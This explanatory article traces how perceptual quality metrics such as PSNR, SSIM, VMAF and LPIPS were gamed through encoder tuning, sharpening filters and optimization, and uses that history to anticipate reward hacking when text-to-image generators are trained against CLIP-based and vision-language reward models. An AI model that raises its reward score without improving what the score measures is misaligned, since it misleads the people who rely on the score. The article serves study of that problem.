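# What the history of gamed perceptual quality metrics predicts for vision-language reward models

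## What are perceptual metrics and image reward models, and what does it mean to game one?

A perceptual quality metric is a formula or trained program that gives an image a score meant to predict how good it will look to people. Engineers who work on compression, streaming and photo restoration rely on these scores because asking people is slow and expensive. An image reward model similarly scores pictures that a generator makes from a text prompt, but its score is also used to train the generator, which changes in whatever direction raises the score. Either score can rise while the pictures stay the same or get worse.

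VMAF, the video metric that Netflix developed with university partners, is a clear example of a metric that can be gamed. In *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG*, Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues (2021) applied contrast and sharpening filters to six video clips and asked 114 people to compare the results. VMAF rose by 46% on average, yet viewers chose the untouched version in 58.3% of direct comparisons across all filters. Extra contrast does not always make a video look worse, and viewers ranked one filter, a tone-mapping method, above everything else. But that filter and the one they liked least raised VMAF by nearly the same amount, so the score increase could not be used to tell which one viewers preferred.

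### Comparing an image with its original

VMAF is a full-reference metric, meaning that it scores a processed image against the original it should match. A no-reference metric works from the processed image alone. The simplest full-reference metric in wide use is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. It starts from the mean squared error (MSE): subtract each pixel of the copy from the same pixel of the original, square the differences and average them. Then

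PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

where MAX is the largest value a pixel can take, 255 in an ordinary 8-bit image. The result is in decibels, and higher means closer to the original.

If every pixel in a copy of a four-pixel image is 10 too bright, the MSE is 100, the ratio is 65,025 / 100, and the PSNR is 28.1 dB. If instead three pixels are perfect and one is off by 20, the squared errors are 0, 0, 0 and 400, their mean is again 100, and the PSNR is again 28.1 dB. PSNR therefore cannot distinguish the copy that is slightly brighter all over from the one with a speck in it.

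The same thing happens with real photographs. In *Image Quality Assessment*, Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) distorted a picture of a boat in five ways, tuning each distortion to the same MSE of 210, or a PSNR of about 24.9 dB. The brightened version looks fine, but the blurred and heavily compressed versions plainly do not.

Their alternative was the structural similarity index, SSIM. It slides a small window over both images and, at each position, compares average brightness, contrast (how widely the pixel values spread), and structure (the correlation between the two patterns after adjusting for brightness and contrast). It multiplies the three results, then averages the products over all the windows. Only identical images score 1. The brightened boat scores 0.99, the contrast-stretched one 0.92, and the compressed one 0.69. These scores are much closer to how a viewer would judge the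 images.

SSIM lightly penalises changes that a simple adjustment could undo. For example, raising a patch's average brightness from 100 to 110 lowers its score by less than half a percent. The metrics therefore disagree widely about changes in contrast. In *On VMAF's property in the presence of image enhancement operations*, a Netflix memo (Li, 2020), one video frame given a plain contrast boost scored a poor 24.4 dB on PSNR, a nearly perfect 0.987 on SSIM, and 100, the maximum, on VMAF.

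Learned perceptual metrics compare images by their activations inside a neural network rather than by their pixels. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best known, LPIPS. It passes both images through a network already trained to recognise objects and records the activations at several layers. At each position in each layer, it scales the activations to unit length, takes the difference between the two images, weights each channel and squares the result. It then averages over positions and sums over layers to get a distance, so a lower number means a closer match. The recognition network stays fixed, and only the channel weights, of which the widely used VGG version has 1,472, are learned from human judgments.

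### How engineers check a metric

Researchers usually check a metric against people's ratings of a fixed set of distorted images. Wang and colleagues compressed 29 photographs to different degrees, producing 344 images, and had viewers (mostly male college students) rate each on a scale from "Bad" to "Excellent". They adjusted for how harshly each person rated, averaged the ratings into one score per image, and measured how well each metric's scores tracked those averages.

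One of their measures, and now a standard one, is Spearman's rank correlation. Rank the images by human score, rank them again by the metric, and take the difference d between the two ranks of each image. With n images and no ties,

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

If the metric swaps two neighbours among five images, two of the rank differences are 1 and the rest are 0, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The correlation is 1 for identical orderings and −1 for a complete reversal. The sizes of the gaps between scores don't affect it.

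Zhang and colleagues showed people an original patch with two distorted versions, asked which version was closer to the original, and counted how often each metric agreed with their answers. People often disagree with each other on this task. If four viewers in five pick the left patch, the expected agreement between two random answers is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. Over all the test sets, human consistency was 73.9%. Distances computed from off-the-shelf recognition networks, before any fitting to human judgments, scored 67.0% to 68.9%. SSIM scored 63.1%, and plain pixel error scored 63.2%.

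In the 2004 test on compressed photographs, SSIM beat PSNR on every criterion. The newer test behind that last pair of numbers included shifted and warped patches, which SSIM was not designed for. A metric's measured performance depends on the test images. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) add in *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems* that reusing the same few test sets for years invites overfitting to them.

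Li's memo illustrates the limit. Li made a variant of VMAF that leaves out enhancement gain, the extra score an image gets for having more sharpness or contrast than its original. On two collections of rated videos, the variant matched human ratings as well as the standard version did. Li then scored a single frame after histogram equalization, a filter that spreads out the brightness values. The standard version gave it 144.0, before the usual cap at 100, and the variant gave it 78.7. The rated videos contained only damage from compression and rescaling, so correlation with their ratings could not show which version to trust on that frame.

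### Scoring a picture that has no original

A text-to-image generator starts from a prompt, so there is no original image to compare its output with. The reward models used to train these generators must therefore score the image alone or, more often, the image together with the prompt.

Many image reward models descend from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. One part of CLIP turns an image into a long list of numbers, and another part does the same for text. Training pushes the lists for a picture and its caption to point in the same direction. The cosine of the angle between two lists then scores how well the picture fits the text. The score is 1 when the lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a score of (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96.

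An image can match its prompt without being one that people like. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao et al., 2026) describes HPSv2 and PickScore as CLIP models fine-tuned on human preference data. To produce this data, people compared images for the same prompt and picked the better one. Fine-tuning raises the score of the image they picked relative to the one they rejected.

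An aesthetic scorer keeps only CLIP's image encoder and adds a small network that turns the image features into a score for visual appeal. It doesn't receive the prompt, so an attractive picture of a horse gets the same score whether the user asked for a horse or a tennis racket.

A vision-language judge is a large model of the sort that can answer questions about a photograph. Its builders can ask it to write out a score, attach an extra output layer that returns a number, or read off the probability it gives to a particular answer. Hong and colleagues take the last route in a scorer of their own. They show an image to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an openly available model, ask whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts, and compute

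score = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no)).

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and "no" a probability of 0.6, the image scores 0.75.

| Scorer | Takes in | Puts out | Human data behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR, SSIM | Image and original | Decibels; a similarity of at most 1 | None |
| VMAF | Processed video and original | 0 to 100 | Quality ratings of videos |
| LPIPS | Image and original | A distance, lower is closer | Choices of the closer of two patches |
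| CLIP-based scorer | Image and prompt | A similarity | Captions, then choices between pictures |
| Aesthetic scorer | Image | A number for appeal | Ratings of appeal |
| Vision-language judge | Image (or several) and text | A score, a preference or an answer's probability | General training on images and text, sometimes preference data too |

Some teams also reward a generator using an object detector, which checks whether the things in the prompt appear in the picture but doesn't measure how good the picture looks.

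### Measuring, choosing and training

The harm a scorer's mistakes do depends on how people use the score. Mistakes do the least harm when people only measure the quality of finished images that were made without regard to the metric. A mistaken score then puts a wrong number in a table but doesn't change the images.

A metric's mistakes have more influence when it is used to choose among candidates. Netflix uses VMAF to decide which resolution to send when bandwidth is limited. *VMAF v1* (Bampis, Li and colleagues, 2026), which announces a new version of the metric, reports that the old one tended to favour moving to a higher resolution too early, so viewers saw compression artifacts when a softer, lower-resolution picture might have annoyed them less. The harm is limited because every candidate comes from an ordinary encoder, so even the worst choice is fairly decent.

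That protection disappears when the score is the objective, because the score then shapes the images themselves. Ding and colleagues tested this with 17 full-reference metrics. For each metric, they took a compressed copy of a photograph and repeatedly altered its pixels to improve its score against the original. Every score improved substantially. Some metrics led back to the original photograph, but many others led to a picture that looked worse than the compressed copy, even though the original was available as the reference throughout. The artifacts differed from metric to metric.

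Searching for a higher score does not always produce a bad image, and the same kind of search can be used to inspect a metric. In 2004 Wang and colleagues started from a noisy image with an SSIM of 0.30 and searched for images with higher and then lower SSIM, while holding the MSE, and therefore the PSNR, fixed. The upward search reached 0.93 and preserved the picture's local structure well, while the downward search reached −0.54 and reversed contrast in places.

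### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is raising the score used in training without improving what the score was meant to measure. Hong and colleagues' formal definition is narrower and requires the true objective to get worse. The wider definition is more useful for images, because a score that keeps rising while the images get no better is no longer measuring their quality.

Both definitions depend on knowing what the score was meant to measure, which is not fully settled for pictures. Human opinion is the usual standard, but Wang and colleagues point out that one observer will score the same image differently under different instructions. Viewers may also prefer a less faithful version. They liked the tone-mapped clips better than the originals, so the filter made the clips more appealing. But a codec is software for compressing a video and playing it back faithfully, so someone comparing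 codecs wants to know how much of the original survived, and for that purpose the filter's changes are errors. Siniukov and colleagues concluded that such comparisons need a check on similarity to the original as well as viewers' votes.

People sometimes game a metric on purpose. In *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion*, Zvezdakova, Zvezdakov and colleagues (2019) set out to show how a competitor could cheat in a codec comparison. They tuned the settings of two stock filters with a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps and varies the best attempts so far. On one clip, this raised VMAF from 68 to 74 while SSIM fell only from 0.88 to 0.86. Ding and colleagues gamed metrics unintentionally. They were trying to recover the original photograph, but ordinary optimization exploited the metrics' weaknesses.

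Gaming a metric deliberately and gaming it through optimisation are less different than the word "cheating" suggests. Zvezdakova and colleagues chose the filters and the goal, but the search found the settings, and it would have run the same way for an engineer who believed that a higher VMAF meant a better picture. Intent matters mostly for the remedy. Organisers of a codec comparison can ban a filter and disqualify anyone who uses it, but in a training run there is nobody to disqualify, so the remedy has to be a change to the scorer or the training procedure, or a person looking at the pictures.

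It is unclear how well the older metrics' failures predict those of the newer scorers. HPSv2 and PickScore, like VMAF, were fitted to human opinion on a fixed collection of images, and training a generator against them can produce images unlike any in that collection. But a reward model has no original image to compare a picture with, and at most has a prompt. Full-reference metrics do have an original, and many of those that Ding and colleagues tried still failed. A generator can also change anything in a picture, whereas a contrast filter has only a few settings. The newer scorers might repeat the old failures on a larger scale, or fail in ways that no filter could have produced.

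## How did video encoders raise their scores without better pictures?

An encoder is a program that compresses video. Developers have found two main ways to raise an encoder's quality score without improving the picture. They can tune the encoder's many small choices to one metric, or they can filter the picture before compressing it, usually by sharpening it. The first method goes back to PSNR and SSIM, and developers discussed it openly.

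### Tuning for PSNR and SSIM

A typical encoder cuts each frame into blocks and can store any block in many ways. For each option it estimates the distortion D (how far the decoded block will be from the original) and the number of bits R, and it keeps the option with the lowest value of

D + λR

where λ sets the price of a bit. If D is the squared error, these choices push PSNR about as high as the bit budget allows. Developers who consider squared error a poor guide to appearance add psychovisual options, which shift the choices towards keeping things that viewers notice, such as texture and film grain.

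With film grain, a higher PSNR can mean a worse-looking picture. Suppose an encoder has too few bits to exactly store a patch of grain whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 10. If it replaces the grain with a flat patch of the same average value, the mean squared error is 100 and the PSNR is 28.1 dB. If it instead adds fresh grain of the same strength, the two grain patterns are uncorrelated, so their variances add and the error is 200, or 25.1 dB. The fresh grain would usually look more like the original, yet it scores 3 dB lower.

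In May 2010 Jirka Klaue told the mailing list for x264, an open-source encoder, about a comparison of x264 with the rival format VP8 on PSNR and SSIM. Garrett-Glaser (2010), in *VP8 versus x264*, advised turning off the psychovisual options in both encoders and running x264 with "--tune psnr" or "--tune ssim", depending on the metric. VP8 already came tuned for PSNR, so a test at default settings would compare an encoder tuned for PSNR with one tuned for viewers.

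Klaue asked for an example of a video that looks better with a lower PSNR. Garrett-Glaser, an x264 developer, replied that any video would do: "It'll look much better without --tune psnr", though its PSNR would be much lower. This is one developer's opinion, not the result of a viewer test, and Garrett-Glaser had a reason to explain away a poor PSNR result. The setting itself is better evidence, because x264 had a mode that one of its own developers thought made video look much worse and recommended for metric comparisons. The advice did make those comparisons fairer, since both encoders would be tuned for the same metric, but it meant testing x264 with settings that Garrett-Glaser would not have recommended for watching.

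The same problem remained with AV1, a newer format. Streaming Learning Center's *SVT-AV1 and Libaom Tune for PSNR by Default* cites a contact on the SVT-AV1 side, who said that AV1's two main encoders both tune for PSNR unless the user chooses something else. A test on two short files supported this for libaom, where files encoded with no tuning option had the same size and VMAF score as files explicitly tuned for PSNR. Sixteen years after the x264 exchange, developers still treat a high score and a good picture as different settings. SVT-AV1 4.0, released in January 2026, added one tuning mode for still images that targets MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM that works at several scales, and another for "Image Quality", according to Alliance for Open Media's *SVT-AV1 4.0 Boasts Major API Updates*.

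This kind of tuning does limited damage because the encoder still stores the picture it received. A filter changes the picture itself, and VMAF is unusually sensitive to some filters.

### Why extra contrast raises VMAF

Netflix built VMAF out of simpler measures. Visual information fidelity (VIF) and the detail loss metric (DLM) compare each frame with the original, and a third measure tracks motion. VMAF calculates VIF at four scales, from fine to coarse. A regression model fitted to viewers' ratings combines all of these into one score. A perfect copy gets 1 on both VIF and DLM, but as Li explains in the Netflix memo, both can go above 1, and VMAF rises when they do.

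VIF, which researchers have also used directly as a training loss, compares two amounts of information: how much a viewer could learn about the original from the copy, and how much from the original itself. It assumes that the eye adds some noise of its own in both cases. It models each small patch of the copy as

copy = g × original + extra noise

The gain g is the covariance of the two patches divided by the variance of the original patch. Compression and downscaling act like a blur and make g less than 1. Multiplying every pixel value by 1.5 makes g equal to 1.5 and adds no noise. Write S for the variance of the original patch, V for the variance of the extra noise and N for the variance of the eye's noise. Then, for one patch,

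VIF = log₂(1 + g²S / (V + N)) / log₂(1 + S / N)

For a whole image, VIF adds up the top half over all the patches, adds up the bottom half, and then divides.

Suppose S/N, the signal-to-noise ratio, is 10. An exact copy has g = 1 and V = 0, so the two logarithms are equal and VIF is 1. A compressed copy with g = 0.8 and added noise equal to the eye's own scores log₂(4.2) / log₂(11), or about 0.60. The copy with 1.5 times the contrast scores log₂(23.5) / log₂(11), or about 1.32.

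This is partly reasonable, because stronger contrast lifts faint detail above the eye's noise, so a viewer may really see more of it. The proportional gain is also largest where the texture is faintest. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, the same boost gives 1.70. But the formula has no penalty for too much contrast. Tripling the contrast at a ratio of 10 gives 1.88, and VIF falls only when pixels start to reach pure black or white and detail is lost.

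DLM gets above 1 by a different route. It starts with a wavelet transform, which turns an image into coefficients for vertical, horizontal and diagonal detail, here at four scales. It splits each coefficient T of the processed image into a restored part R, which counts as detail from the original, and a leftover A, which counts as something added. If O is the matching coefficient in the original, then normally

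R = clip(T / O) × O

where "clip" limits the ratio to between 0 and 1. Blurring shrinks R, and nothing can make it larger than O.

The exception is for contrast enhancement. DLM computes the angle whose tangent is the ratio of the vertical and horizontal coefficients at the same spot. If the processed image's angle is within one degree of the original's, DLM treats the change as contrast enhancement and sets R = T, however large T is.

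For example, if the two original coefficients are 8 and 6, raising the contrast by half turns them into 12 and 9. Their ratio is unchanged, so the angle stays at 53.1 degrees and DLM counts all of the 12 and the 9 as restored detail. The final DLM value is restored detail divided by original detail, after adjustments for what the eye can notice, so it can now exceed 1. If a filter raised only the first coefficient, giving 12 and 6, the angle would move to 63.4 degrees and the exception would not apply. R would be 8 and 6, and the surplus 4 would go into A. The second half of the DLM method scores A, but the original VMAF left it out and so had no separate measure of what a filter adds.

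Sharpening and histogram equalization act like local contrast boosts, so they can trigger both effects. Li tried them on the first frame of Akiyo, a standard test clip, with no compression and with VMAF's usual cap at 100 switched off. The untouched frame scored 97.4, because perfect copies don't always score exactly 100 on VMAF. The sharpened frame scored 112.0 and the equalized one 144.0.

The two filters raised the score in different ways. Equalization pushed both VIF and DLM above 1 at every scale. Sharpening left VIF at 0.76 on the finest scale and just below 1 on the others, so the 15-point rise almost certainly came from DLM, which rose to 1.07. Fixing VIF alone would not have stopped sharpening from raising the score.

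### Capping the gain

Netflix published the memo and a fix on 13 July 2020, according to its *VMAF* repository. The fix, Li's "no enhancement gain" (NEG) variant, caps g at 1 in VIF and stops the contrast exception from raising R in DLM. Users can adjust both limits to allow a little credit for enhancement, but NEG allows none.

The table gives Li's results for the Akiyo frame. The last two rows are compressed versions from libaom.

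| Version of the frame | VIF, fine to coarse | DLM | VMAF | VMAF NEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 1.00 at all four scales | 1.00 | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 0.76, 0.96, 0.99, 1.00 | 1.07 | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Histogram equalized | 1.05, 1.08, 1.08, 1.07 | 1.17 | 144.0 | 78.7 |
| Ordinary libaom | 0.80, 0.98, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.99 | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| libaom with VMAF tuning | 0.71, 0.97, 0.99, 1.00 | 1.04 | 104.8 | 87.7 |

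NEG penalizes both filters as well as withholding the bonus. The sharpened frame scores 12 points below the untouched one, and the equalized frame almost 19 points below it. A codec comparison needs this penalty, but viewers might not agree with it, and the memo has no viewer ratings for these frames. If people liked the equalized frame about as much as the original, 78.7 would be too low, whereas 144.0 was too high.

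In ordinary use, where video is damaged only by compression and rescaling, NEG scores are typically just 1 to 3 points lower than standard ones. They are still on a lower scale, so comparing one encoder's NEG score with another's standard score is misleading.

### Sharpening inside the encoder

The last two rows of the table show why Netflix acted. Google had added a "tune=vmaf" mode to libaom that processes frames before compressing them to raise their VMAF scores. On Li's frame, at the same compression setting, this mode scored almost 10 points higher than ordinary libaom on VMAF but almost 6 points lower on NEG.

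The ordinary encode had the higher VIF at the three finest scales, so by that measure it kept more of the original. The tuned encode still had the higher VMAF because its DLM was above 1. One frame at one setting is weak evidence of how much the mode gains on typical video, but Siniukov and colleagues cite a larger test by libaom's developers. Preprocessing let them reach the same VMAF with 37.91% fewer bits, about eight times the 4.69% saved by the older kind of tuning, which changes the encoder's D + λR choices to favour VMAF.

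Banning filters from codec comparisons is hard. Li points out that a filter can be the first step inside an encoder, and if the encoder is proprietary, outsiders can't easily separate the filter from the compression. Changing the metric was easier than checking every encoder. The scores also mattered because the Alliance for Open Media, the industry group behind AV1, names Netflix's VMAF software as the standard tool for calculating metrics in its own codec tests.

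Encoder developers soon targeted the new version too. The Alliance for Open Media's change log for libaom lists work on a second mode, "tune=vmaf_neg", with its own preprocessing settings.

SVT-AV1 got a VMAF mode much later, in version 4.2.0 of July 2026. The release notes in VideoHelp's *Complete Version history / Release notes / Changelog / What's New for SVT-AV1* give its target as an improvement of about 15% in VMAF BD-rate "at minimal PSNR loss". BD-rate is the average difference in bitrate between two encoders at equal scores. StreamingMeme's *SVT-AV1 adds VMAF tuning without runtime VMAF evaluation* (2026) explains that the mode never calculates VMAF while it runs. It applies an unsharp mask, a standard sharpening filter, to the brightness of each frame, and sharpens noisy frames less. By 2026, developers already knew what would raise VMAF and could build it into the encoder instead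 of searching for it on each video. Mild sharpening may well please some viewers, but a target expressed in VMAF and PSNR can't show whether it does.

### The Moscow tests

Most of the independent evidence comes from a group at Moscow State University that runs an annual codec comparison. Readers had been asking the group to switch to VMAF. In the 2019 study, Zvezdakova and colleagues looked for filter settings that would raise VMAF while leaving SSIM almost unchanged, and tried them on four videos compressed with x264.

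An unsharp mask raised VMAF from 68.2 to 72.0 on one frame of a time-lapse video, while SSIM fell from 0.879 to 0.878. Histogram equalization raised VMAF from 51.0 to 53.1 on a frame from a crowd scene, while SSIM fell from 0.715 to 0.712. The before and after frames look nearly identical, so VMAF rose without a visible improvement. Sharpening did not raise VMAF on the crowd scene, and Zvezdakova and colleagues concluded that low-contrast videos are the easiest to exploit. Although they tested only four videos and ran no viewer test, the group kept SSIM as the main metric in its comparisons.

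In the much larger 2021 study, Siniukov and colleagues tuned each filter separately for each of 618 videos, using the video's first ten frames. The most effective filter was CLAHE, a form of histogram equalization that works region by region and limits how far it stretches the contrast. It raised VMAF by a median of 50.2% and a maximum of 218.8%, with gains above 86.8% for a quarter of the videos. Plain histogram equalization, which has no parameters to tune, still raised VMAF by more than 37.9% for a quarter of the videos.

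Whenever a filter lowered the score, the researchers kept the original video and recorded a gain of zero, so these figures are what someone trying to cheat could gain, not the filter's average effect. The researchers also compared each filtered video with its own uncompressed original, which already scores around 100. A 50% gain therefore means a score of about 150, which the usual cap would hide.

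Compressed video starts with a lower score, which leaves room for the score to rise. Siniukov and colleagues therefore repeated the test on several videos with the x265 encoder, at five bitrates from 2 to 10 megabits per second, and the scores still rose. The gains were generally larger at high bitrates, which limits the practical harm somewhat because a good encoder already scores close to the cap there.

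The viewer test collected 1,584 votes on only six videos. The original's 58.3% share of wins is fairly close to an even split, and Siniukov and colleagues describe the versions as mostly indistinguishable. The votes are therefore good evidence that VMAF can rise a lot while quality stays about the same, but weaker evidence that the pictures got worse. Siniukov and colleagues say that quality fell in most cases where VMAF rose by more than half, but they support that with example frames, some of which look clearly overprocessed.

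The researchers also tested NEG on 22 compressed videos. Combining sharpening with gamma correction (a curve that lightens or darkens the midtones) raised the NEG score by 5.93% on average and by up to 23.6%, with gains above 5% in 15 videos. They judged that videos tuned for NEG looked better than videos tuned for standard VMAF. NEG therefore reduced how much gaming could raise scores, and probably how much it harmed the picture, but encoders could still game it.

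The formula for VIF suggests why. The cap on g matters only above 1, and compression usually leaves g below 1. Take a patch with a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, where compression has reduced g to 0.8 without adding noise. Its VIF is log₂(7.4) / log₂(11), or 0.83. If the encoder sharpens the patch before compressing it, so that g ends up at 1, VIF is 1.00 and the cap never applies. Siniukov and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their results and would also explain why libaom's developers found preprocessing worthwhile for NEG. Whether this counts as cheating is debatable. The sharpened patch is arguably closer to the original because it ends up with the same contrast, but the improvement came from a filter that would work with any codec, and a codec comparison is supposed to exclude such gains.

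### When viewers like the enhanced version

The main defence of standard VMAF is that enhancement deserves credit. Netflix designed the metric to predict what people at home perceive, and Li accepts that sharpening and contrast can improve a picture "if applied properly". The Broadcast Knowledge gives the example of a video shot on an overcast day. If one encoder makes the scene slightly brighter and bluer, viewers may prefer that version even though it is less faithful to the source. According to a summary by Fora Soft, a video software company, Netflix advises using NEG to compare codecs and the standard model to judge compression and enhancement together.

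This is a fair account of what VMAF is for, but the standard score is still unsafe to maximise. Viewers' liking for contrast presumably peaks and then falls, and a safe score would have to fall at about the same point. According to Li's memo, VMAF tends to overrate quality even when people overuse these filters. CLAHE raised VMAF by 68% on average across the six videos and tone mapping by only 37%, yet viewers in the Moscow test ranked tone mapping higher.

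A better argument for VMAF is that it can be easy to game and still be accurate when nobody is gaming it. Neural codecs, which compress video with trained networks, are a good test because VMAF's regression model was trained on conventionally compressed video. Streaming Learning Center's *When Metrics Don’t Mislead* describes a study in which researchers in Ilmenau and Aachen compared two conventional codecs with two neural ones from Microsoft that had not been tuned for VMAF. They compressed six 4K clips to make 216 test videos, had 30 people rate each one in a laboratory, and kept the ratings of 26.

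VMAF and NEG matched the viewers' average ratings best, each with a Pearson correlation of about 0.9 (a measure of how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line). VMAF was at least as accurate on the neural codecs as on the conventional ones. PSNR, an old and crude metric, did best at ranking different encodes of the same clip.

VMAF did much worse on Deep Render's codec. In an earlier test cited in the same article, the codec had a 45% advantage in viewers' ratings but only 3% in VMAF scores. The article attributes the gap to the kinds of errors codecs make. Microsoft's codecs still produce familiar faults such as blur, whereas codecs like Deep Render's can invent plausible detail that differs from the original. Here VMAF missed a real improvement, whereas sharpening had raised its scores without improving the picture. NEG helps make VMAF harder to fool, but it doesn't make it more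 accurate on new material.

### VMAF v1

Netflix released VMAF v1, a new generation of models, in June 2026. Most of the changes address blind spots that have little to do with gaming. The new models can detect banding, the visible steps in what should be a smooth sky, and damage to colour, which the old ones ignored because they measured only brightness. They also adjust for viewing distance. Netflix removed VIF, the measure that took the most computation, because it no longer added enough to justify it, Fora Soft reports.

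Two of the changes affect enhancement directly. First, Bampis and colleagues announced that NEG is now on by default, so users no longer have to pick a separate model to get it. Netflix describes NEG as a "conservative quality metric" that helps preserve creative intent, meaning the look that a film's makers chose. For Netflix, at least, this settles the argument about the overcast day. If the makers wanted a grey sky, a bluer one is an error even if viewers would enjoy it more.

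The second change is that v1 includes the half of the DLM method that the original VMAF left out, which scores the leftover part A. Bampis and colleagues added it to make the metric more sensitive to blockiness and similar artifacts, but it could also matter for sharpening. In the earlier example, a contrast boost raised a coefficient from 8 to 12. NEG holds R at 8, and since T = R + A, the remaining 4 goes into A. If v1 keeps that arithmetic, it will treat the extra 4 as something added to the picture and lower the frame's score, whereas the old NEG model only ignored it. v1 also drops VIF, so encoders can no longer raise the score through g.

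v1 treats enhancement differently, so its score should in theory be harder to raise with a filter, but new tests are needed to show how much harder. The Moscow group's 23.6% figure is for the old NEG model. Because v1 uses different measures, its figure could be much lower, or another filter could work. Sharpening before compression might still raise the score, because v1 keeps DLM and the cap still has no effect on detail that compression has weakened.

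Many people will also keep using the old model for a while. Netflix still documents it alongside v1. In November 2026 FFmpeg, the free tool many engineers use to calculate VMAF, still defaulted to version 0.6.1, which gives sharpened video a higher score.

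## What happened when metrics became training objectives?

Developers usually use pixel error to train neural networks that restore or compress images. Metrics that better match human ratings looked like an obvious replacement. Ding and colleagues tested this idea with full-reference metrics, first by optimizing single images against them and then by training networks on them.

### Recovering a picture from noise

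The single-image test is the one in which several metrics turned a compressed photograph into something worse. It involves no network. Given a reference photograph x, a program adjusts a starting image to find

y* = the image y with the smallest D(x, y)

where D is the metric, written so that lower means better. The correct answer is x itself. If a metric fails this test, it is unlikely to be a safe guide for a network that has to work from a damaged copy.

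Ding and colleagues also ran the test starting from random noise. Optimizing for MS-SSIM recovered the photograph, as did optimizing for DISTS or for PAMSE and NLPD, two metrics that measure errors more directly. Like LPIPS, DISTS compares features from a recognition network, but it tolerates swapping one patch of texture for a similar one, such as grass for other grass. In the paper that introduced DISTS, the same researchers found that LPIPS recovered most of the structure and detail from noise but left visible artifacts. GMSD, which compares the strength of edges, failed badly, as did GTI-CNN, a network trained to disregard small shifts and rotations.

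For many of the weaker metrics, optimization recovered more of the picture when it started from the JPEG-compressed copy, because that copy already had roughly the right brightness in each area. A flawed metric can therefore seem adequate when the search starts close to a good picture.

### When two images share the same features

This kind of search can get stuck at an image that no small change will improve, even though a better one exists elsewhere. It can also fail because the metric gives its best score to many different images, so the score can't guide the search to the right one. Ding and colleagues blame the second problem for most of the bad images.

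Most metrics first convert each image into a set of features and then compare the features. The conversion is injective if two different images always get different features. Ding and colleagues call the other conversions surjective, by which they mean that several images can share the same features. (In mathematics, a surjective mapping is one that reaches every possible output, and a mapping can be both surjective and injective.)

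Suppose a metric measures only the size of the jump between neighbouring pixels. A row of four pixels with values 10, 20, 20, 10 has jumps of 10, 0 and 10. The row 110, 120, 120, 110 has the same jumps but is much brighter. The row 10, 20, 20, 30 also has the same jumps, but it rises at the end where the original falls. Both altered rows have a distance of zero from the original under this metric, so the search could stop at either one.

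Adding the four pixel values as features would fix this, because no other row has the same values. DISTS includes the input image among its features for this reason, according to *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021).

Metric designers often discard information on purpose. GTI-CNN discards details of position so that a slightly misaligned photograph isn't scored as damaged. This is sensible for judging existing photographs, but during optimization it lets the search change those details without worsening the score.

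A metric can also fail because of how it combines its local measurements. GMSD compares edge strength at every location and takes the standard deviation of the resulting similarities, with zero as the best score. If the similarity is 0.5 at all four locations in a tiny image, the standard deviation is 0 and the score is perfect. If it is 1 at three locations and 0.9 at the fourth, the standard deviation is 0.043, so GMSD scores an almost undamaged image worse than one with heavy damage everywhere.

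An injective metric gives its best score only to the original image. A restoration network rarely reproduces the original exactly, so how the metric ranks imperfect images matters more in practice. Pixel error is injective, yet it can give the same score to a slightly brighter copy and a copy with a speck in it.

### Forty-four networks

For the main study, Ding and colleagues kept ten of the 17 metrics and added mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the pixel differences. The selection was not very strict, since GMSD stayed in. They then used each of the 11 metrics to train a network for each of four tasks:

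- denoising, with heavy random noise added to the photograph
- deblurring, with simulated motion blur
- super-resolution, which here meant enlarging a small image to four times its width and height
- compression to at most a quarter of a bit per pixel.

Every network trained first on MAE and then on the metric under test. This was fair to the metrics and probably helped them, because several are sensitive to the starting point.

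In 43 of the 44 cases, the network trained on a metric scored better on that metric than the ten other networks for the same task. The exception was a deblurring network trained on MAE, which came second on MAE. So if a network's pictures looked bad, the likely cause was the metric, not a failure to optimize it.

To find out how the pictures looked, the researchers recruited 25 people aged 18 to 22. Each trial showed the outputs of two networks on either side of the original, and the viewer picked the better one. Eleven metrics make 55 pairs, so 20 test photographs and four tasks gave 4,400 comparisons, and at least five people judged each one. A statistical model then turned the votes into a score μ for each network, such that

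probability that A beats B = e^μA / (e^μA + e^μB)

A network with a lead of 1 point should win about 73% of the time.

### What people preferred

LPIPS and DISTS produced the best pictures for deblurring, super-resolution and compression. They were statistically tied except on super-resolution, where DISTS was better. On the fourth task, denoising, MS-SSIM and MAE were best.

Most surprisingly, training on MS-SSIM brought no statistically significant improvement over MAE on any of the four tasks, even though MS-SSIM predicts human ratings far better than MAE does on the standard test collections. Many of the other metrics did worse than MAE. The networks trained on them had started from MAE-trained versions, so the extra training had probably made the pictures worse.

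The table's first column of numbers gives each metric's rank correlation with human ratings on TID2013, a standard collection of 3,000 artificially distorted images. The other columns show how well each metric's ranking of the 11 trained networks matched the viewers' ranking.

| Metric | TID2013 | Denoising | Deblurring | Super-resolution | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | not given | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
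| MS-SSIM | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| VIF | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| FSIM | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| GMSD | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| VSI | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| LPIPS | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| DISTS | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

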